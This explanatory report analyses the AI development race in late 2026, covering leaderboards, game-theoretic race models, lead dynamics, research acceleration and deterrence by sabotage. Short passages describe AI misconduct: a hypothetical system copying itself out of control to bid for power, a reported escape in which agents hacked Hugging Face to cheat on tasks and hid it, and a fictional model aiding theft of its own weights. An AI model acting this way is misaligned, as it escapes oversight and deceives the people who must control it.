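# How competition among AI developers determines which system first reaches a decisive capability level

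## What the race is for and what counts as crossing first

Several companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, are competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most intellectual work better than people. They train large models on huge numbers of computer chips, sell access to those models, and increasingly use them to help build the next generation. Much of this is ordinary business rivalry over customers and revenue. But some researchers think AI could become powerful enough to give whoever holds it a lasting advantage over everyone else. Being first would then matter far more than it does for phones or search engines. The winner might be a company, the state behind it, or the AI system itself if its makers lose control of it.

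### The competitors in late 2026

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier, meaning the most capable models, as largely a contest among three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build their own models. China has dozens of developers, compared with a few leading companies in the United States. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, and the food-delivery company Meituan entered in June 2026 with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu also have model families. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

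In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In September, an earlier version of the index gave the top Anthropic and OpenAI models 53 points each, Meta's best model 48, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash, the third-strongest open-weight model, 42. The forecasting group AI Futures estimated the Chinese lag at about seven months. These figures cover only released models, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, notes that insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI fear what their unreleased models can do. The list of front-runners also depends on what one counts. Parekh compared model scores, revenue and valuations, and called the frontier a two-horse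 race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later, Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, used the same phrase for Anthropic and Google, and described OpenAI as stuck in a "down-round trap" (a down round is a fund-raising at a lower valuation than the last).

Governments support both groups, in different ways. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI, and President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report both in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), but they do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. AI Futures likewise saw no sign in 2026 that the Chinese government had merged the country's projects into one. The US government is also trying to slow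 Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). American developers and the government are also clamping down on methods that Chinese companies have long relied on, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*.

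### The decisive capability level

In the larger sense, the prize is the decisive capability level, the level of AI capability that would let its holder, human or machine, secure a lasting advantage over all rivals. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Reaching the level makes such an advantage possible but does not guarantee it, because the holder might never seek it or might try and fail to get it.

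Rendall and colleagues collect suggestions about how the holder of an advanced AI system might use it to gain dominance. AI that speeds up its own improvement could open a lead faster than rivals can respond. AI might also find and destroy an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would neutralise the adversary's nuclear deterrent.

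No test can measure the decisive level directly, because it depends on what rivals have, so modellers use milestones defined by tasks. AI Futures (2025) define an Automated Coder as an AI that can fully automate the coding work of a project aiming at human-level AI, replacing its entire coding staff. Under their 2026 update, the leading developer has an Automated Coder when it would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. AI Futures treated this milestone as still ahead. One of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, guessed in the update that an Automated Coder would speed up coding by a factor of about 20, compared with about 2 at the time of writing. The present figure is disputed. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an internal survey, whereas a study by the evaluator METR found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low.

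The later milestone is top-human-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures defines superintelligence as a still more advanced level, at which AI's margin over the best humans is twice the best humans' margin over the median professional. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) defines a "takeoff period" that starts with the Automated Coder and ends with expert-dominating AI, and represents capability between them as an index from 0 to 1.

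Neither milestone is the decisive level. If three developers reach expert-dominating AI in the same month, that doesn't give any of them a lasting advantage over the others. A developer might conceivably gain one from a weaker system that is extremely good at breaking into computers, if no other developer had one. Some models of the race also assume a much smaller prize than Bostrom's. In Gan's model, developers compete for commercial leadership, which may be closer to what their managers think about on most days.

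### Three questions about being first

The question of who wins the race combines three questions: which developer first has a system at the decisive level, which system first acts on its power, and whether that developer or system is right about what the system can do. The first developer to reach the decisive level may not know it has done so, and another developer's system may act first.

Suppose developer A has the strongest system in the world in January and keeps it in testing for six months. In March, a weaker system at developer B finds a way to copy itself out of the company's control. It estimates a 60 percent chance of prevailing against everyone who would try to stop it, and makes the attempt, but its real chance is 5 percent. If anyone crossed first, it was A, even though B's system acted first. A failed bid for power could still do enormous damage. B's directors could make a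 similar mistake. They might hand their system control of something vital because they overrate its abilities or its loyalty.

A system can act outside its developer's control long before it is strong enough to dominate anyone. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the agents did this to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed their misbehaviour. Cheating on a task is very different from seeking power, so the episode is weak evidence about which systems would make a bid for power. But it does count against the assumption that systems will stay within their developers' control until they are strong enough to win.

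Outsiders also find it hard to judge capability correctly. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes and missiles, is not easy to count, and that assessments of its capability are imprecise and often wrong. Two states could look at the evidence, each conclude that it would win, and go to war as a result.

### If there is no single line

One objection is that "the decisive level" may not exist, because capability is uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the research group Epoch AI's index by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led overall, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record in mathematics, but it trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering. Similarly, among newer models, Artificial Analysis had GPT-6.2 Astra ahead on robotics and scientific research workflows, while Fable 5.2 led the overall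 index. Gul expects different Chinese companies to overtake the Americans in different fields, perhaps with no single company ever in the lead.

Advantage also depends on factories, armies and law. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even the most brilliant ideas must still be procured and produced. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to erase any lead. Law already constrains developers of far less capable systems. ByteDance had one of the most capable video generators of 2026 but, as Gul recounts, paused its global release after Hollywood studios threatened legal action.

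These points seriously weaken the idea of a finish line, but they do less to weaken the worry behind it, because a range of capability levels can replace the single line. Let p be the chance that an AI's holder would succeed if it tried to secure a lasting advantage, given the AI's capability and what the holder's rivals have. A finish line is the special case in which p jumps from 0 to 1. If factories and armies get in the way, p rises gradually, and a holder that is further along still has better odds than one that is behind. The holder's own estimate of p then matters more than it would with a single line. A holder whose p is 0.3 has to decide whether to try, and it will probably try sooner if it mistakes 0.3 for 0.8.

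If the decisive level is a band rather than a single point, several developers are also more likely to be inside it at the same time. In the full-speed scenario that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, 18 months pass between the Automated Coder and expert-dominating AI. If the decisive band were about that wide, a rival seven months behind would enter it well before the leader reached the top of it.

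The objection would succeed outright if defence always kept up, so that p stayed near zero however capable the AI became. The race would then be about money and ordinary power, and who came first would matter much less. Fearon's argument, pushed far enough and extended beyond nuclear weapons, amounts to the claim that defence would always keep up, but nobody has established whether that is true.

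### Why developers that fear the outcome still race

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown, and Google's leadership agreed. Martin thinks the companies nevertheless see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage.

The dilemma begins with a safety-speed trade-off, which Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman put at the centre of an early formal model of an AI race. Effort, computing power or time that a developer spends on safety is not available for reaching higher capability sooner. Gan writes this as a budget. Computing power goes to serving customers (i), to capability research (x) or to safety research (s), and the shares sum to one:

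i + x + s = 1

In Gan's full-speed scenario, x is 0.50 and s is 0.05, which leaves 0.45 for customers. A developer could therefore do more safety research without slowing down by serving fewer customers and losing the revenue. The trade-off between safety and speed can also be weaker than the equation suggests, because some safety work may speed up development. One forecaster at AI Futures thinks alignment problems, meaning mismatches between an AI's goals and its developers' intentions, have already reduced how much AI helps engineers.

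A developer that skimps risks a disaster, and that risk is usually expressed as a hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The probability of disaster over the year is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because the disaster can happen in a later month only if it did not happen in an earlier one. The difference is large at higher rates, since 5 percent a month for 18 months adds up to 0.90 but gives a probability of 59 percent. Racing can raise the monthly rate while reducing the number of months, so its effect on the total is unclear without further assumptions.

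A table of average payoffs, based on invented numbers, shows how the trade-off becomes a dilemma. Two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. Whoever arrives first gets a prize worth 100 and the other gets nothing, but a disaster leaves both with nothing. If they choose the same speed, each is equally likely to arrive first. A fast developer beats a careful one nine times in ten. The chance of disaster is 10 percent if both are careful, 30 percent if only one is fast and 50 percent if both are fast.

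| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | A 45, B 45 | A 7, B 63 |
| **A fast** | A 63, B 7 | A 25, B 25 |

If B is careful, A gets 45 by being careful and 63 by being fast (0.7 × 0.9 × 100). If B is fast, A gets 7 by being careful and 25 by being fast. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 25 each, although each would get 45 if both were careful. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. Both developers would prefer a binding agreement to be careful, but without one, each does better by breaking its promise. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but it is not a binding agreement of this kind. Gan notes that it commits them to safety controls and audits, with no penalties and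 no limit on speed.

The equilibrium depends on the numbers. If the chance of disaster when both developers are fast rises from 50 to 90 percent, each gets only 5 from racing a fast rival but 7 from staying careful. There are then two equilibria, and in each one developer races and the other is careful. The result is different if the risks stay at their original levels but a rival's safe success is worth 60 to the loser instead of nothing. Against a careful rival, a developer then gets 72 from care and 67 from speed. Against a fast rival, it gets 45 from care and 40 from speed, so both developers choose care even without an agreement.

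## How leads over rivals grow and shrink

A developer can stay three months ahead of a rival for years while its advantage in capability grows very large. Suppose the follower goes through the same stages as the leader at the same pace, but L months later. If C(t) is the leader's capability at time t, the follower's is C(t − L). The lead in time is always L months, but the ratio of their capabilities, C(t)/C(t − L), depends on how capability grows.

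### From months to capability

If capability doubles every d months, a developer with a lead of L months is always 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival. The best-known estimate of d comes from METR, whose *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached horizons of 27 hours.

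If the length of tasks AI models can do doubles every 3.6 months, a developer with a three-month lead has a model that can do tasks 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, times as long as its rival's can. When the leader's model can do 27-hour tasks, the rival's can do 15-hour tasks. The ratio is 1.2 for a one-month lead and 3.9 for a seven-month lead.

These ratios look more precise than they are, because benchmarks are better at ranking models than at measuring the gaps between them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that interval spans 13 months of progress, longer than most of the leads people argue about. METR has since added harder tasks, but a task 1.8 times as long still isn't necessarily 1.8 times as valuable.

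The ratio behaves very differently when growth feeds on itself. In a simple version, the percentage growth rate is proportional to capability, so a system that is twice as capable also improves twice as fast:

dC/dt = kC²

The solution is C(t) = 1/(k(T − t)), where T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Real growth would hit some limit before then. If the leader has τ months left before T, the follower has τ + L, and the ratio is 1 + L/τ. For a three-month lead:

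| Months left before T | Ratio, exponential growth | Ratio, self-feeding growth |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 13 |

In the last column, the follower still reaches every level three months after the leader, but far more progress now happens in three months.

This assumes the two developers follow the same law. If AI doubles the leader's pace and the follower has no comparable AI, the leader gains an extra month of ordinary progress every month. Internal deployment, meaning use inside the company only, keeps this advantage with the leader, whereas selling its best model lets rivals use it in their own research.

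### Does AI research feed on itself?

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought splits the feedback loop into three stages in *Updates from METR report* (2026). First, more capable AI supplies more research labour. Second, the added labour increases total research effort, though a shortage of chips for experiments may limit the gain. Third, the increased effort produces more capable AI.

An example with invented numbers shows why the strength of each stage matters. Suppose a doubling of capability doubles research labour, but scarce chips limit the rise in total research effort to 1.6 times. If the next doubling needs 1.4 times as much research because the easy ideas have been used, it takes 1.4/1.6, or 0.875, times as long as the last one. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 3.5 and the third about 3.1. If these ratios held, an endless series of doublings would fit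 into 32 months. But if each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, the times are 4, 5 and 6.25 months, and progress slows even though AI is doing more of the work.

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase and saw no bottleneck ahead, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimate that AI accounts for a 1.7-times speedup. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast gave less than a 4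 percent chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. Barring a deliberate slowdown, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly meaning that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

All of this is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a different figure, estimating that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) brought the number to a wider audience.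 The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures the share of work Claude led, not how much faster research became. If the AI-led 26 percent took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. AI could also speed up the remaining work, so the true effect might be larger.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

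That jump may have a more ordinary explanation than the explosion it resembles. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's loss had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A LessWrong user, gw, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, which would make the jump a one-off. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the jump is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen text is small.

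Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. METR's researchers hypothesize that this is because models may differ in how well they turn additional written output into better results, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, but noted that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Changes in training have also sped up progress before, without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found an acceleration when reasoning models arrived, although one of its four measures showed none.

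Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. At the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Things may have changed in those few weeks, but the October statement deserves more weight because it came with measurements, while the November one was a remark in an interview.

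Other internal data count against a runaway process. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the lengths of tasks that AI completes inside companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, which might be further ahead. METR found similar weaknesses. When models designed evaluations for METR, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass a standard benchmark's tests.

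Comparing the companies' models gives a rough check on Anthropic's acceleration. If Anthropic had progressed twice as fast as Google for a full year, it would have gained a year's worth of progress at Google's pace. But at the end of September, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index, so Anthropic has not yet opened a visible lead. Its acceleration may have come mostly in the last few months, or in models it has not released.

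AI has probably sped up research noticeably at one leading developer. This is much weaker than showing that each doubling will come faster than the last. Davidson now considers early automation much more likely than before, but an explosion only moderately more likely, because a shortage of chips could still slow progress later. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

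### How followers catch up

Followers rarely have to repeat all of the leader's work. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year. A product can help rivals even when its maker keeps the method secret, because rivals learn from it that the result is possible. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable one, R1, four months later.

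Developers have become more careful about disclosing information that could help competitors. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss record shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. But researchers who change jobs take their knowledge of methods with them, and California, where most of the American developers are based, generally doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. In 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for its new superintelligence group.

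A follower can also copy a model by training on its outputs, which is called distillation. In its R1 paper (2025), DeepSeek reports training smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 samples prepared largely with R1. One 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by large-scale reinforcement learning, without R1's answers. DeepSeek was copying its own model, but a rival can do something similar if it gets enough answers from the leader's model. To make this harder, the leader can block suspicious accounts, hide the model's reasoning, or not release the model.

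Theft gives a follower more than distillation does. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and maybe the weights too. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes two such thefts in a fictional scenario. A Chinese developer more than six months behind steals an American company's model. Later, a misaligned American model that handles much of its company's security lets another theft succeed so that a copy of itself can run elsewhere. The scenario is not evidence that this will happen, but it identifies a problem with relying on AI to guard a lead.

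Rivals have no need to steal a model whose weights are openly released. Such releases help the weakest developers most, and a developer's lead over the whole field may depend on what its least secretive strong rival releases. A follower with more chips can narrow the lead by running more experiments and more AI researchers, while one that steals a model but has few chips will soon fall behind again.

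These channels can keep a lead steady even when the leader does better research. Let G be the gap, in months of progress at the leader's usual pace. Each month the leader advances by a, the follower advances by b through its own research, and copying closes a fraction c of the gap:

dG/dt = a − b − cG

The gap settles where this equals zero, at G = (a − b)/c. With invented values of a = 1, b = 0.6 and c = 0.05, the follower ends up 8 months behind. If copying becomes twice as effective (c = 0.1), the gap settles at 4 months. If AI instead doubles the leader's pace (a = 2) and nothing else changes, the gap moves towards 28 months, though it would take years to get close. The formula shows why a stable gap in the past is poor evidence that the gap will stay stable, and why secrecy can help a leader as much as faster research.

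### The gaps at the end of 2026

The gaps among the top American companies are small enough for a single release to close. Google had gone more than seven months without a proprietary model above its cheaper Flash class when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the new model scored 53, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model of that kind. Argon used an average of 62,000 output tokens (chunks of text) per task, compared with Astra's 27,000, but discounted prices still made Argon cheaper to use. By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead again with newer models.

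Public scores leave out unreleased models. Companies also run their AI with perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders can, according to Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes. A company that leads on the public index could therefore have weaker internal AI than a rival.

The gap between American and Chinese models is larger. AI Futures estimates it at about seven months. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

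A new US rule aims to widen the American lead over China. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which let them avoid export controls. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

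Moonshot expected that its release cycle would at least double. If it doubled and each release brought the same advance as before, Moonshot would progress at half its previous speed. A developer that started seven months behind and slowed this much would be 13 months behind after a year, and at METR's doubling time the ratio of task lengths would rise from 3.9 to about 12. This is close to a worst case for China. It assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power and finds no substitute, although Meituan has already trained a model entirely on Chinese chips.

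### Whether a few months could be decisive

Bostrom's early picture of a decisive strategic advantage involved a project that leaps ahead very quickly. Many people concluded that slower growth would prevent such an advantage, because other projects would always be only slightly behind. Daniel Kokotajlo disputed this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage if it chose to.

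The faster technology advances, the more progress a lead of a given length contains. Suppose an industrial power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have defeated them. If technology advanced 10 times faster, a three-year lead would contain as much progress. At 100 times the speed, a lead of less than four months would contain that much, and leads of that length are common.

Kokotajlo later wrote a review conceding that a key part of the argument was flawed. The argument does have a gap, because if invention becomes 100 times faster, spying, copying and reverse engineering might speed up too, and the four-month lead might shrink to days. In the formula above, a and c would both rise. A leader would need progress to speed up more than imitation. That is possible, since a company can keep AI researchers and their discoveries inside its own data centres, but it doesn't follow from fast growth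 alone.

Recent work from Forethought estimates how fast progress could become. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down. At that pace, a seven-month lead would equal about six years of progress at the earlier rate. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden give about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. In the ten-year case, three months would bring at least two and a half years of progress.

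Another Forethought piece by Davidson, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), considers how one country could pull ahead of the others without attacking them. Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep their shares of world output. But if growth accelerates as an economy gets larger, the leader's share rises, and the leader may end up producing nearly everything.

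The replies mostly dispute the speed. Factories and procurement set some limits, and the pace of software progress is also disputed. Many improvements to algorithms help only in very large training runs, so AI researchers could find fewer of them without more chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical innovation that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. Davidson concludes that this effect does slow progress, but probably only slightly. That conclusion relies on a guess about how companies measure progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

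On current evidence, a lead of a few months is probably too short to be decisive. Even if the whole economy moved at twice the normal pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, a seven-month lead would equal 14 months of ordinary progress, and no great power is helpless against weapons 14 months newer than its own. A lead as short as today's could be decisive only if progress accelerated by a further ten times or more, or if the leader made a breakthrough in a narrow field such as hacking, where a small margin could matter a great deal.

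### Sabotage of a project about to win

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state which saw a rival close to AI dominance would sabotage the project. It might begin with spying, go on to covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and finally bomb data centres. Since each great power knows the others could do this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want states to make the threat explicit and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

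If the threat of attack works, it limits how large a lead can usefully become. A developer three months ahead gains little if reaching the last month provokes an attack.

Critics doubt the analogy with nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an unmistakable attack. This scheme instead requires a state to strike first, based on its judgement of a rival's research. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the think tank RAND question whether sabotage would be reliable enough to deter anyone and warn that it could lead to escalation. A developer can make sabotage less effective by spreading its work over many sites, keeping copies of its weights and improving its defences.

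Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on detection. States can use satellites to count data centres, but not to detect a better algorithm. A state might therefore miss a real bid for dominance, or attack a project that was nowhere near one.

Even a moderate chance of losing a very expensive data centre might be enough to make a government cautious. But self-feeding growth makes the timing much harder. In the earlier table, the ratio facing a rival three months behind rises from 2, when the leader has three months left, to 13 less than twelve weeks later. In that time, the rival's government would have to notice the change, agree on what it meant and decide to risk a war. A state that doubts it could do this has a reason to strike early, when the evidence that anyone is about to win is weakest.

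## Trading safety for speed in a one-shot race

A developer slightly behind its rivals can overtake them without better ideas or more chips by moving effort from safety to capability, but they can do the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models the outcome when every team chooses its level of safety once and only the first to finish matters. Much of the later theory of AI races extends or challenges this model.

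### The model

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. That team succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect these probabilities.

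A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Full safety lowers a team's score by one point, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. At µ = 2, the best possible team taking every precaution would only tie with an average team taking none.

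How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. Suppose that no team knows any capabilities, even its own. This is less odd than it sounds, because a company can know its staff and budget without knowing how hard the AI will be to build. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the cut gains it εes/µ. The cut also lowers its chance of success by ε whenever it wins, which costs ε/n on average. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

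es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

Suppose instead that each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's. A more capable team still ends up with a higher score, so a team wins if all the others are less capable, which has probability (x/µ)^(n−1). Cutting safety by ε lets it beat rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′) higher, where s′ is the rate at which chosen safety rises with capability. Setting the gain from those extra wins equal to the cost of winning less safely gives

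es(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x, so s = x/(en − e + 1)

If everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the two most capable teams matters. Say the leader chooses s. The second team can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, and would then succeed with about that probability. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s to it. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, and the leader picks the highest safety level that meets this condition:

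s = Δ/e

In each case a result above 1 means full safety. The table gives the chance of disaster at e = 1 and µ = 2, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 0 | 0.60 |
| Own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| All capabilities | Δ/e | 5/12 | 0.67 |

For example, when two teams each know only their own capability, the winner's capability averages 4/3. The winning team sets its safety level at half its capability, so the average chance of disaster is 1/3.

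### Why information can raise the risk

A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting safety than a team that knows nothing about any team's capability, because the weak team will rarely win, while the uninformed team expects to win as often as anyone else. In the two-team example, a team with capability 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2, while one with 1.8 chooses 0.9. A disaster is then likely only if every team is weak, and for large µ the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ.

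When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. A leader ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, however capable both teams are. Close races become rarer as µ grows, but only in proportion to 1/µ. Public information is therefore the most dangerous case when µ is large, meaning that skill matters a lot.

Public information is never safer than private information at e = 1, but it can be when enmity is lower. For two teams with e = 0.5, the formulas make public information safer when µ is below about 1.67 and more dangerous above that. At µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 42 percent with public information and 56 percent with private. At µ = 3, the chances are 16 percent and 8 percent. A trailing team that can tolerate losing gives up when it sees even a modest gap, whereas a weak team that can't see its rival keeps cutting corners in case the rival is weak too.

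Under the formula Δ/e, a leader trades its lead for safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reaches a similar result with computing power instead of capability. It finds that a small subsidy to one player may not increase safety, but one so large that nobody else can compete lets that player focus on safety.

Lower enmity also increases safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose the winner gives away half and the others find the donations 20 percent as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then has the same effect as an enmity of 0.56, and a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.54 instead of 0.30. But if the two best teams are equal, the promise has no effect, because Δ is zero and so is safety.

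That is close to the three-way tie between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the end of September 2026. Taken literally, the model predicts that companies in that position take almost no precautions. These three do take some, so at least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong for them.

### A less safe winner or a different winner

In this model, racing makes the winner more dangerous but doesn't change which team wins. The most capable team wins in all three cases. With no information, every team chooses the same safety level, so teams rank in the same order by score as by capability. With private information, a team's score rises with its capability. With public information, the leader gives up just enough safety to stay ahead.

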